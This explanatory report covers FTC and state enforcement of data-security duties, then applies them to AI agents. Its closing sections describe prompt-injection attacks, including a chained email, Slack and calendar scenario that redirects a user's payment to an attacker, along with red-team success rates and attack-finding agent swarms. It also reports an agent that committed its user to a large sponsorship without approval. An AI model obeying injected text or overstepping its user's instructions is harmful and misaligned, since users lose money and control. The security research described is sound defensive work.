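The FTC counted more than stolen card numbers as injury in the GoDaddy case. It included the time customers had spent resetting logins and repairing their sites, and the likely harm to people who visited those sites. Most visitors did not know that GoDaddy was involved, so they could not have avoided the harm. The agency treated them as consumers even though they were not GoDaddy's customers. This was easiest to do in a settlement, because no judge had to agree.

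In January 2025, when Lina Khan was still chair, the commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the settlement with GoDaddy, the FTC announced. Under Ferguson, they voted 3–0 to make the order final on May 21, 2025, according to *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Parker Poe. GoDaddy had 90 days to set up a security program. It had 180 days to meet more specific requirements, according to TechRadar's *FTC tells GoDaddy to shape up and secure its hosting services*. These included securing or disconnecting unsupported equipment, watching for unauthorized changes to system files, and adopting multi-factor authentication that resists phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up their logins). Each of these measures addresses an allegation in the complaint.

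### Illusory Systems

Illusory Systems, which did business as Nomad, ran a bridge between blockchains, the shared digital ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency. To use assets from one blockchain on another, a person sent them to the bridge, which locked them up and issued an equal amount of substitutes on the other blockchain. Programs called smart contracts carried out these transfers whenever a request met the conditions written into them, without an employee's approval.

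In June 2022 the company changed the code of one smart contract in response to a security audit. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, the new code and an existing entry in one of the contract's tables together caused the contract to stop checking whether requests were genuine, so it would carry out any request it had not already processed. Hackers began using the flaw on August 1. As word spread, others copied the method in hundreds of nearly identical transactions, and within hours they had emptied the bridge of about $186 million. "White hat" hackers took some of the money to keep it from thieves, and they gave it back. The company recovered about $37.5 million, but users lost more than $100 million.

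The FTC alleged that Nomad had mostly tested whether the contract accepted valid requests (the "happy path") and not whether it rejected bad ones. The company had no clear process for receiving reports of flaws, no written security plan and too few security staff. It had no automatic system for spotting strange transactions and heard of the attack from a social media user. Its lead engineers first debated whether the screenshots were fake. It also had not built a "kill switch" that could halt the bridge at once. An engineer on a plane had to pass code snippets back and forth in a chat with the manager on duty, and the bridge was empty by the time they shut it down.

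Nomad already knew about much of this. Months earlier, an engineer had told the chief executive that poor testing had let a serious flaw into the live product. A senior engineer had proposed circuit breakers that anyone could trip. One of Nomad's marketing pages mentioned the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers."

Count 1 charged unfairness, for failing to use reasonable software development practices. Count 2 charged deception. Nomad had called itself "security-first", and its social media account had quoted the chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". In private, the executives refused to refund a user who had lost money to a bug, and the chief operating officer reasoned that "there are no guarantees of safety."

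The commissioners voted 2–0 to accept the settlement in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reported that Illusory neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC (2025) invited public comments until January 20, 2026, after which it could make the order final, withdraw from the settlement or seek other terms. It is unclear whether the order has become final. The agency cannot seek penalties for violations until the order is final, although Illusory agreed to comply from the day it signed.

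The FTC had made similar charges about code, testing and bug reports against the phone maker HTC in 2013 and against TRENDnet soon afterwards. Most of the agency's security cases concern personal information, and the parties can dispute whether its exposure hurt anyone. That argument defeated the unfairness charge against D-Link and left the LabMD case in doubt. But in Illusory, thieves took money directly from users, and the complaint does not depend on anyone's personal data. If a court had applied the cost-benefit test, the result would have strongly favored the FTC. With $100 million at stake, a safeguard that reduced the chance of such a theft by one percentage point would have been worth $1 million.

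### A consent order, clause by clause

The Illusory settlement is also a useful example because the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* has most of the usual parts. It first prohibits the company from misrepresenting, in connection with any product or service, the extent to which it uses secure development practices or protects consumers' financial assets. Section 5 already forbids such misstatements, but one that also violates an order can bring civil penalties.

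The next provision requires Illusory to set up a security program within 30 days if it operates a bridge. It must put the program in writing, show it to the board at least once a year and name an employee responsible for it. This basic structure dates from the 2002 Microsoft order, which required the company to identify the risks to customers' information, choose safeguards suited to its size and to the sensitivity of the data, and keep testing them, but did not prescribe any particular safeguard. The FTC has kept this approach ever since, because a fixed list of technical measures would go out of date long before a 20-year order expired.

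Illusory must likewise assess its risks every year. Its safeguards must reflect the volume of assets at risk and the likelihood that someone will steal them. The Third Circuit would have weighed the same quantities in Wyndham's case, but the order requires Illusory to assess them in advance and keep records.

The Illusory list omits access controls, presumably because the bridge was emptied without a stolen login, but they are common in other orders. DFRLab found them in eight of the 14 orders that followed the LabMD ruling, and multi-factor authentication in six. These controls are meant to limit the damage when one account is compromised. The FTC had complained, for instance, that Uber let its engineers and programs share a single key that gave full access to one of its cloud data stores. Seven of the 14 orders also require the company to log and monitor access to sensitive information.

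Illusory must adopt "secure software development and testing practices" and check every year that its safeguards work. Other orders are more specific. Twelve of the 14 require penetration tests, and three require code reviews. The vaguer wording in Illusory's order could lead to the same stalemate between experts that Judge Tjoflat described in the LabMD case.

The clause on stopping the system is much easier to enforce. For any system that allows "irrevocable actions such as the unrecoverable transfer of funds", Illusory must have a quick way to pause or limit it when it behaves unexpectedly. If that is technically infeasible, the executive in charge of security must explain why in a sworn statement to the FTC within 90 days. The company must also monitor its services for anomalies, which should help it recognize when to pause a system.

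Illusory must also choose service providers that can protect the assets they handle, and require them by contract to do so. The FTC added this duty to its standard terms in 2007, in a settlement with Guidance Software, which sold tools for investigating computer breaches. No vendor had caused Guidance's own breach. DFRLab's researchers infer that the agency was using the order to set a standard for businesses in general, a practice the Eleventh Circuit later faulted.

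An independent assessor then checks the program, first after a year and every two years after that. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor must have access to the relevant code and cannot rely mainly on management's assurances. The report must state how many hours each team member worked. Claims of trade secrecy or attorney-client privilege do not justify withholding the assessor's documents from the agency. Each year the chief executive must certify that the company is complying.

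The rest of the order is mostly administrative, apart from a refund clause. Illusory must return what remains of the $37.5 million it recovered, but the order does not require it to repay the larger sum that users lost permanently. It must also keep copies of its security claims and consumer complaints for five years, and it agrees that FTC staff may pose as customers to check on it.

The order lasts ten years, or longer if the government sues over a violation. FTC policy has long set 20 years for such orders, but the settlement with Illuminate Education, announced at about the same time, also lasts ten years, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The FTC still uses the longer term. In August 2026 it imposed 20-year orders over advertising claims about AI that supposedly listened to people's conversations, as PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reported.

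Orders in other cases go further. Since 2023 the FTC has required Drizly, the tutoring company Chegg and the software company Blackbaud to publish their reasons for keeping customers' information and a schedule for deleting it. It has also bound executives personally in at least five cases. For ten years, Drizly's chief executive must set up a security program at any company he runs that collects information on more than 25,000 people.

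### Do settlements amount to law?

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements function in practice much like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. They observed that the agency's privacy cases had produced hardly any court decisions, yet companies studied the settlements and planned around them much as they would with precedents.

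There is good evidence that this describes how people behave. The FTC cites its earlier complaints as warnings that a later company should have heeded, as it did with Drizly. It keeps adding to its old principles, and it dropped the one on password changes when expert opinion changed. Lawyers pass these warnings on, as when the law firm ZwillGen told other companies to take the GoDaddy action as a reason to assess their weaknesses before a breach.

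An FTC order binds only the company that signed it. Even Illusory has to maintain its security program only in connection with operating a bridge. If it went into another business, it would still be banned from making false claims but would no longer have to have a pause button.

A more serious problem is that settlements explain little. A judge who decides a case has to give reasons, so later readers can see which facts mattered. When Illusory settled, it gave up its right to appeal and the requirement that the FTC state findings of fact and conclusions of law. That leaves readers with the complaint, which is only the FTC's account. The complaint against GoDaddy lists nine groups of failings as unreasonable "taken individually or together", so another company cannot tell whether one of them would be enough to get it in trouble or whether it would take most of them. Companies also settle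 for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as the cost of a long lawsuit.

The dispute over the kill switch shows how this affects firms that signed nothing. In January 2026 four cryptocurrency groups, which said they represented hundreds of companies, objected to the proposed order in the Crypto Council for Innovation's *Comment Submission* (2026). The order does not bind their members, but the groups plainly feared that the FTC would come to expect the same of everyone. According to DL News, which covers the industry, they argued that kill switches are far from standard and can make some software easier to attack. If they are right about the second point, the safeguard has a drawback that the FTC's complaint does not mention. A court would have to weigh that drawback, but because the case was settled, the groups could only send a letter.

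Any legal weight the FTC's views carry comes mainly from its complaints, which counted for more than its orders when the Third Circuit considered whether Wyndham had fair notice. On that reasoning, companies have clearer notice of a practice the FTC has challenged repeatedly. The FTC has objected to unencrypted storage in at least 20 complaints, so a company that still keeps customers' card numbers in readable text would struggle to argue that it lacked notice. A company without a kill switch could fairly argue that it knew of only one contested allegation, against a cryptocurrency bridge.

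## What have state attorneys general added?

Companies that never signed a consent order have had to infer their security duties from the FTC's complaints against other companies. Some state legislatures have written security duties into law for every company that holds certain information about their residents. Attorneys general enforce these laws alongside their states' general UDAP laws, and they can usually seek money for a first violation.

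### Two kinds of law

A UDAP law works much like Section 5. The Massachusetts statute directs courts to be guided by how the FTC and the federal courts read Section 5, so the arguments about injury from the LabMD and D-Link cases can come up again there. California's Unfair Competition Law goes further by covering any "unlawful" business practice, so the attorney general can use it to seek penalties for violations of other statutes. States relied on their general consumer laws when they began looking into OpenAI's agents in 2026.

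At least half the states have a data security law, which requires companies to protect certain personal information. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), 23 states have also passed comprehensive consumer privacy laws, and nearly all of those include a duty to keep data reasonably secure. These laws make the state's case easier to prove. Under a data security law, weak security is itself a violation even if nobody has lost money, whereas under a UDAP law the attorney general has to connect it to a misleading claim or to consumer harm.

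California's Reasonable Data Security Law, passed in 2004, is among the least detailed. It requires "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information" but doesn't list any. In a 2016 report on data breaches, Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, set the minimum at 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. She wrote that a company lacked reasonable security if it skipped any that applied to it. Her report did not bind the courts. California's newer privacy regulations require some businesses to have an independent cybersecurity audit every year. An executive must certify under penalty of perjury that they have reviewed and understood the audit. The first certifications are due in 2028.

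New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 also requires reasonable safeguards, but it describes a program that will satisfy the law. Under that program, a company puts someone in charge, looks for foreseeable risks, trains its staff and regularly tests its main controls. It chooses capable vendors and binds them by contract, and it disposes of private information within a reasonable time after it stops needing it. FTC consent orders contain much the same terms. The act names few specific technologies, and it lets small businesses scale their safeguards to their size.

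Massachusetts has the most detailed rules of the three. Since March 2010 its regulations have required anyone who holds a resident's Social Security, driver's license or financial account number to keep a written security program. Companies must also encrypt this information on laptops and when they send it over public networks, keep firewalls and security updates reasonably current, and lock a username after several failed logins. They may not leave a manufacturer's default password in place, a rule that would have barred Wyndham's password, "micros". Only current users may have active accounts.

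The Massachusetts list also shows how such rules become outdated. It does not require multi-factor authentication, which the FTC began citing in 2022, or encryption of files on a company's own servers. The regulations require each item on the technical list only where it is technically feasible.

All three states' laws protect defined categories of personal information. If a company's software loses customers' money without exposing any records, as Nomad's did, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the UDAP law.

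### 23andMe

23andMe sold mail-in DNA tests that reported on customers' ancestry and health risks. In 2023 an attacker got into about 14,000 customer accounts by credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one site on another in case people reused them. Some of the logins came from an earlier breach at MyHeritage, a genealogy site that 23andMe had encouraged its customers to join.

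Those accounts gave the attacker access to DNA Relatives, a feature that lets customers who share DNA see information about one another. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026), a coding error in the feature allowed doctored queries to the company's database. The attacker took information about nearly 7 million people, or almost 500 for each account broken into.

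The login attempts came in two waves, in May and September 2023, according to PPC Land's report on California's complaint. Both waves produced unusual login patterns without triggering an alert. California says the company began investigating only after the attacker offered the data for sale and demanded a ransom. The attacker's advertisement singled out customers of Ashkenazi Jewish and Asian-Pacific Islander descent.

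On July 14, 2026, 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, announced a settlement of claims against 23andMe. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026), they alleged that the company did not compare customers' passwords with lists of stolen ones, require multi-factor authentication or properly limit the rate of login attempts. They also alleged that it had no monitoring likely to catch a breach and did not properly investigate a massive spike in logins, fix known flaws or adequately test its design features.

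The company first denied that there had been a breach, then blamed customers for how they had used their passwords. That defense would have some merit under Section 5, since customers could have chosen new passwords, but it could apply at most to the 14,000 people whose accounts the attacker entered. Better passwords of their own would not have protected the other victims, because the attacker reached their data through a relative's account.

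A company could also have foreseen this attack. In January 2022, New York's attorney general published a guide to credential stuffing for businesses after finding 1.1 million compromised accounts at 17 companies. The older Massachusetts rule on locking a username after repeated failed logins gives little protection, since an attacker with a stolen list may need only one try per account. Checking passwords against known breaches addresses the problem much more directly.

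23andMe's bankruptcy, filed in March 2025, limited how much the states could collect. The settlement recognized $150 million in claims, but the company's estate had many other creditors, and the states received $18 million, or 12 cents on the dollar. Connecticut received $887,729 and Arizona $612,269. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* described Arizona's share as civil penalties. A separate $46.75 million class-action settlement was open to customers who filed claims by February 17, 2026.

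According to Connecticut, 23andMe's new security requirements came from its bankruptcy sale, in which founder Anne Wojcicki bought the customer data through a nonprofit. The buyer agreed to stronger security, risk analysis and an advisory board. It also agreed to follow comprehensive privacy laws without claiming any exemption and to let customers delete their data. The Connecticut Attorney General said a settlement would probably have included many of these terms if the company had stayed out of bankruptcy. Infosecurity Magazine's *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement* less precisely presented the requirements as part of the states' deal.

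California stayed out of the coalition's settlement. It had sued in state court in May 2026, citing five laws, including its data security law, its genetic privacy act and the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that 23andMe told the public there had been no security incident in its systems while it was negotiating with the attacker and paying a ransom. On October 19 the state announced a $6 million settlement, which still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). Customers keep the right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed, according to Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026).

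No court ruled on whether 23andMe's security was unreasonable, so the states' findings remain allegations. But a large and politically mixed group of attorneys general made them together.

### Illuminate Education

The states and the FTC took action over a breach at Illuminate Education, whose software stores student records for schools. In late December 2021, a hacker logged in with the credentials of an employee who, according to the FTC, had left three and a half years earlier. The hacker had access for 13 days to the records of about 10 million students, including birth dates, addresses and health-related information.

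The FTC alleged that Illuminate had kept the records in readable text until at least January 2022 and had no effective way of detecting threats. A vendor had warned the company about numerous vulnerabilities almost two years before the breach, according to the National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026). Illuminate had told schools that its practices met or exceeded industry best practices and that it would report breaches promptly. It took nearly two years to notify some districts, which represented more than 380,000 students. The FTC brought one unfairness charge over the company's security and two deception charges over its security claims and its promise of prompt notice.

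California, Connecticut and New York announced their settlement with Illuminate Education on November 6, 2025, about a month before the FTC proposed its order. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* (Marashlian, 2025) compares the two sets of demands. The FTC finalized its order on June 5, 2026, by a 2–0 vote.

| Subject | FTC order | State settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None | $5.1 million (California $3.25 million, New York $1.7 million, Connecticut $150,000) |
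| Security program | A comprehensive program | A program with access controls, monitoring and vulnerability management; Connecticut adds penetration tests |
| Old logins | No separate rule | California requires a check every quarter that only current employees have access |
| Backups | No separate rule | California requires Illuminate to isolate backup databases from active ones |
| Unneeded data | Stop collecting it, delete it and publish a retention schedule | Connecticut requires an inventory, data minimization and a right to delete; California requires reminders to districts to review stored data |
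| Breach reports | Tell the FTC after notifying any other government body | California requires direct notice to its justice department |
| Outside checks | An independent assessment at the start and every two years, for ten years | Connecticut requires Illuminate to monitor its vendors and bring school contracts into line with state law |

The federal order also bans false claims about security and breach notices, and it requires a yearly certification from the company's security chief. The proposed version already covered deletion and a retention schedule, and public comments led to further changes. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, credits the group's own comments with strengthening the section on data minimization, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more data than it needs.

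Marashlian, a lawyer who advises companies on such cases, called the FTC's approach light-touch and concluded that meaningful enforcement increasingly comes from the states. He is right about the detail, since a company can easily tell whether it has checked its list of active logins this quarter, and that check would probably have closed the account the hacker used. The lack of a fine is weaker evidence of leniency, because the FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. California and Connecticut, by contrast, had their own student privacy laws, which each was enforcing for the first time.

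The FTC's order also has advantages, since it protects students in states that did not sue and subjects the company to an outside assessor for a decade. Illuminate has to satisfy both sets of terms, and isolating only Californian students' backups would make little sense.

### Counting the states' work

Troutman Pepper Locke counted 307 state enforcement activities on privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 through April 2026. The annual total rose from 31 in 2022 to 65 in 2024 and 99 in 2025. The firm counted 43 in the first four months of 2026 and projects about 130 for the year. Groups of five or more states accounted for three activities in 2020 and 31 in 2025.

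The firm's count of "activities" includes industry sweeps, published guidance and letters as well as lawsuits, settlements and investigations. Only 27 of the 43 entries for 2026 are investigations or actions, and one of those concerns two juveniles. The firm leaves out seven older actions and 37 North Carolina robocall cases filed on a single day, which would have brought the total to 351. Leaving them out is sensible for studying trends, but it shows how much the total depends on the counting rules.

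The growth is mainly in privacy, which makes up 203 of the 307 entries. Cybersecurity accounts for 68. The number of cybersecurity entries rose from 15 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, but there were four in the first four months of 2026, a pace of 12 a year. AI has 36 entries, and eight of the 12 from 2026 are guidance, letters or statements of priorities. The firm tagged one AI entry as concerning security or misuse.

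Three of the four cybersecurity entries in 2026 did not follow a breach. Texas acted against a security camera maker and a network equipment maker, and West Virginia acted against a consumer electronics company. The FTC's unfairness charge against D-Link, over similar products, failed because the agency could not identify a victim. If the states win these cases, they will have gone further than the FTC did, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

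The payment figures need the most care. The firm found payments in 63 of 259 investigations and actions, with a median of $530,000 excluding the 12 largest settlements. It suggests that early engagement helps explain why the other 196 brought no payment. But its data do not record when matters close, so some of the 196 may be unfinished. The report's text mentions settlements of more than $12 million each with a carmaker and a gaming platform in early 2026, while its list shows no payment for either and a total of $560,000 for the period. The law firm sells advice to companies facing these investigations, and it used AI to compile the data. The overall rise is too large for these problems to explain, but the figures for smaller categories are less reliable.

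### October and November 2026

Two settlements from the autumn show what attorneys general now ask for after an ordinary breach. On October 16, New York and Connecticut settled with Boston Children's Health Physicians, a pediatric group based in New York, and with XTIUM, its network security provider. In August 2024, hackers entered the networks of 18 XTIUM clients and took the pediatric group's records on about 825,000 New Yorkers and 62,871 people in Connecticut.

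The states say a 2023 audit told the network that it lacked common security policies, an incident response plan and a program for assessing its security vendor. Its security executives had known for at least two years that an archive of more than a million billing records was unencrypted. The vendor, XTIUM, had so little oversight of its own systems that it still could not say how the breach began. Ledda (2026), in *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP*, reported that the two companies would pay a total of $2.7 million and strengthen their security. The network will owe more if it does not comply. The states held each company responsible for its own failures.

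On November 6, four states settled with subsidiaries of the Perry Johnson Companies, which transcribe medical records, over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of more than 13 million people. The hackers used an employee's login, and the company had no multi-factor authentication. Its security software recorded their movements but was too poorly configured to alert the security team. The theft went on for two months, and the company allegedly learned of it from the hackers. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the company will pay $300,000 now and another $9.7 million if it fails to make the required changes.

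The required changes are a written security program, multi-factor authentication, encryption, password management, yearly risk assessments and rules for disposing of health data. New York had already required several of these in a $500,000 settlement with an orthopedics practice, which the National Law Review also described. That settlement added monitoring for unusual activity, the control that failed at both Perry Johnson and 23andMe. Because the same terms recur in these settlements, a company in New York would find it hard to justify not having them.

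### Safe harbors

Some states promise legal protection to companies that follow a recognized standard. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. Under it, a company sued for negligence or another tort after a breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list.

Ohio's list includes the cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the CIS Controls, the list Harris had used in California. The NIST framework describes outcomes, such as knowing what equipment a company has and being able to detect an attack, and leaves the choice of methods to the company. The CIS Controls are a ranked list of specific safeguards, with a starter set for small organizations. When a listed framework changes, companies in Ohio have a year to adopt the changes.

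In Connecticut, a company that follows a listed cybersecurity framework avoids punitive damages but can still owe ordinary damages. Texas offered similar protection in 2025 to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with requirements that depend on size. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need the CIS starter set, and those with 100 or more need a full framework. Utah denies its defense to a company that knew of a threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result.

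Most of these laws concern private lawsuits. Ohio's defense applies to tort claims, so it would not protect a company from an attorney general's suit over a misleading security promise. Oklahoma is an exception. Since January 2026, an organization there can avoid the attorney general's civil penalties after a breach if it used reasonable safeguards and gave proper notice. But Oklahoma ties that protection to reasonable safeguards in general, which leaves open what counts as reasonable, the question the frameworks were supposed to settle. New York's SHIELD Act is more definite because it treats a company that meets certain other rules, such as the federal ones on health data, as meeting the state's security requirement.

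In these states, engineers at standards bodies supply much of the technical meaning of "reasonable." Legislators choose which lists count and what a company gets for following them. This gives companies more notice than a series of settlements does, and Ohio's one-year rule keeps the requirements from becoming outdated, as the Massachusetts list has. Harris treated the CIS Controls as a minimum, so missing one counted against a company. Ohio's legislature used them only as a defense and wrote that it did not intend to create a minimum standard. A company that ignores every framework therefore does not break Ohio's law, but it cannot use the defense.

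A company using one of these defenses has to prove that its program "reasonably conforms" to a framework, and two experts could disagree about that, much as Judge Tjoflat imagined them disagreeing about LabMD. A company may also follow a framework faithfully and still be exposed through a new kind of product that the framework's drafters had not considered.

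## Which of these security duties apply to an AI agent?

Most of the security duties in past consumer protection cases also suit AI agents because an agent, like other software, depends on passwords, access rights, logs and suppliers. Some duties need adjusting because an agent chooses its own steps. The security cases have no close precedent for prompt injection, or for an agent that exceeds its user's instructions without an attacker involved.

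The table matches allegations from FTC and state cases with the equivalent failure in an agent such as the email assistant. The last column is an interpretation of those cases, not settled law.

| Allegation in past cases | Equivalent failure in an agent | Does the duty carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive access rights (Uber) | The assistant can delete mail and move money when it only has to read a calendar | With adjustment: access should fit the task |
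| Weak handling of credentials (Wyndham, GoDaddy) | Passwords or long-lasting access keys sit in the agent's memory | Unchanged |
| No monitoring (GoDaddy, Perry Johnson) | Nobody notices the agent forwarding files to a stranger | With adjustment: logs should tie each action to the instruction behind it |
| Ignored warnings (Nomad, Illuminate) | The company launches although its own tests show that attacks work | Unchanged |
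| Untested code (Nomad) | The company tests ordinary requests but no hostile emails | With adjustment: testing has to go on after launch |
| Unsupervised vendors (Boston Children's Health Physicians) | The deployer connects outside tools that it never checked | With adjustment: a vendor's text can steer the agent |
| Data kept too long (Drizly) | The agent's memory holds old emails and outdated instructions | With adjustment: some records have to stay for the logs |
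| No quick way to stop the system (Nomad) | The company cannot pause an agent that is making wrong payments | With adjustment, but it rests on one disputed settlement |
| Outsiders' text run as commands (SQL injection cases) | Prompt injection | No precedent for a flaw without a complete fix |
| None | The agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved | No precedent in the security cases |

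### Old duties in new systems

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe several of these failures in agents they set up to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The agents settled about four in five cases the same day, where staff had needed several days. But the company's system for managing access suited employees with defined jobs and could not limit an agent to one narrow task. The agents therefore ran on accounts with far more access than any task required, and reviewers found permissions that no job justified.

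A regulator could object to an agent having too much access on existing grounds, since the FTC had already faulted Uber for letting engineers and programs share one key that gave full access. An employee's access should fit a job, which may stay the same for years, while an agent's access should fit the current request. An email assistant might need permission to read one wedding invitation and make one payment, and then need neither permission until the next request.

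Duties to protect credentials apply to AI agents with even less adaptation. The law firm Baker Botts, in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, warns that agents often use long-lived access keys and that a stolen one rarely sets off an alarm. Keys that expire quickly are a familiar remedy.

Monitoring is harder. Guda's team had logs of what its agents did but could not match them to particular applicants' cases. One agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, so the team had to record the messages between the agents before it could explain a decision. The FTC made a similar point when it alleged that GoDaddy's logs were not detailed enough to show what an intruder had taken. For the email assistant, a useful log would show the user's $400 limit, the emails the assistant read before paying, and the payment.

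The duty to act on warnings applies to AI agents without change. Developers now measure how often attacks on their agents succeed, and many publish the results. Those results could be evidence that a company knew of the problem, as the engineers' warnings were against Nomad. A company that never tested would not create this evidence, but the FTC can treat the lack of testing as a failure in itself, as it did with Nomad.

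Free tools make it easier to charge a company with failing to test its agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, where companies can attack their own agents without hurting anyone. The platform is open source and includes 3,876 ready-made attack tasks. The FTC pointed to free protective software in its case against TRENDnet and could make the same argument about free testing software. An agent needs new tests whenever the developer changes the underlying model, even if the deployer has not changed its own code.

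Chen's team found that attacks hidden in an agent's add-on tools and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) succeeded more often than attacks hidden in emails and other outside content. A careless vendor can therefore cause harm beyond leaking data, because the text it supplies may direct what the agent does.

Old data causes a similar problem. In the credit deployment, someone had left an outdated policy among the agents' reference documents, so the agents kept requiring extra checks for customers who no longer needed them. The FTC usually objects to stale data because thieves might take it, but an agent can also make wrong decisions by relying on it.

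The last row of the table covers agents that do too much. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The case involved no break-in or leaked password. A regulator could charge deception if the seller had promised that the agent would ask first. Otherwise it would have to argue that letting an agent commit its user to such a sum without approval is unfair, and the data security cases offer little support for that argument.

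### Why prompt injection is the hardest case

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because in both, an outsider supplies text and the system treats it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection almost entirely by sending the database its commands and the outsider's text separately. AI models have no dependable equivalent of this defense. Baker Botts cites OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved."

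*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides the defenses against prompt injection into three families. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, add filters that try to detect attacks before the model acts on them, or restrict the system around the model, for example with a rule that an email's contents may never decide where money goes. Such a rule holds even when an attacker has fooled the model, but it also blocks legitimate requests, such as "pay the invoice my landlord just sent."

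### How often attacks still succeed

Early tests made the defenses look stronger than they were because they used fixed attacks written in advance. By the middle of 2025, these attacks had stopped working on the leading models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, used a language model that kept rewriting its attacks to get around each defense. According to Kurakin and colleagues, this raised the attacks' success rates against twelve popular defenses from nearly zero to over 90%.

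Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran a public competition with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no hint of it in its reply to the user.

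The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But these are rates per attempt, and an attacker can send another email for almost nothing. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that persistence kept working.

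In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts made an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, citing the safety document Anthropic released with the model in February 2026, reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so attacks must succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. In these tests, where the agent worked mattered more than whether it had safeguards.

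Chen and colleagues tested complete agent products with attacks they had refined in advance. About 25% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Code, the most robust product, and 55.7% of the attacks planted in outside material or tools succeeded against agents built with Google's development kit. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across model families with no defenses in place.

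Chen's team also found that agents were easier to fool in communication services such as Gmail than in payment services such as PayPal. This difference offers little protection when an assistant uses both. In one of their scenarios, an email adds "update the emergency contact" to a to-do list, a Slack message adds "send the deposit to the emergency contact", and a calendar note asks the agent to work through the list. Each step looks harmless, but together they lead the agent to send the user's money to the attacker.

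Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a fair sample of future attacks. Anthropic said in an earlier description of its browser tests that its automated attacker combined techniques already known to work, so a new technique could succeed more often.

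To find new attack techniques, Kurakin and colleagues used 16 AI agents in eight teams of two, which shared notes on which attacks had come close to working. The agents made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make the model take an irrelevant but mostly harmless action, such as recording made-up blood pressure readings while booking a tutor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted every attack in 87 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 66 through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in ten, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in one each.

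Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attack attempts in about 97% to 100% of scenarios when weaker models ran the attacks without seeing its reasoning. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it did so in 87%. A defense that a company tested honestly last year may therefore be inadequate against today's stronger attackers, even if the product has not changed.

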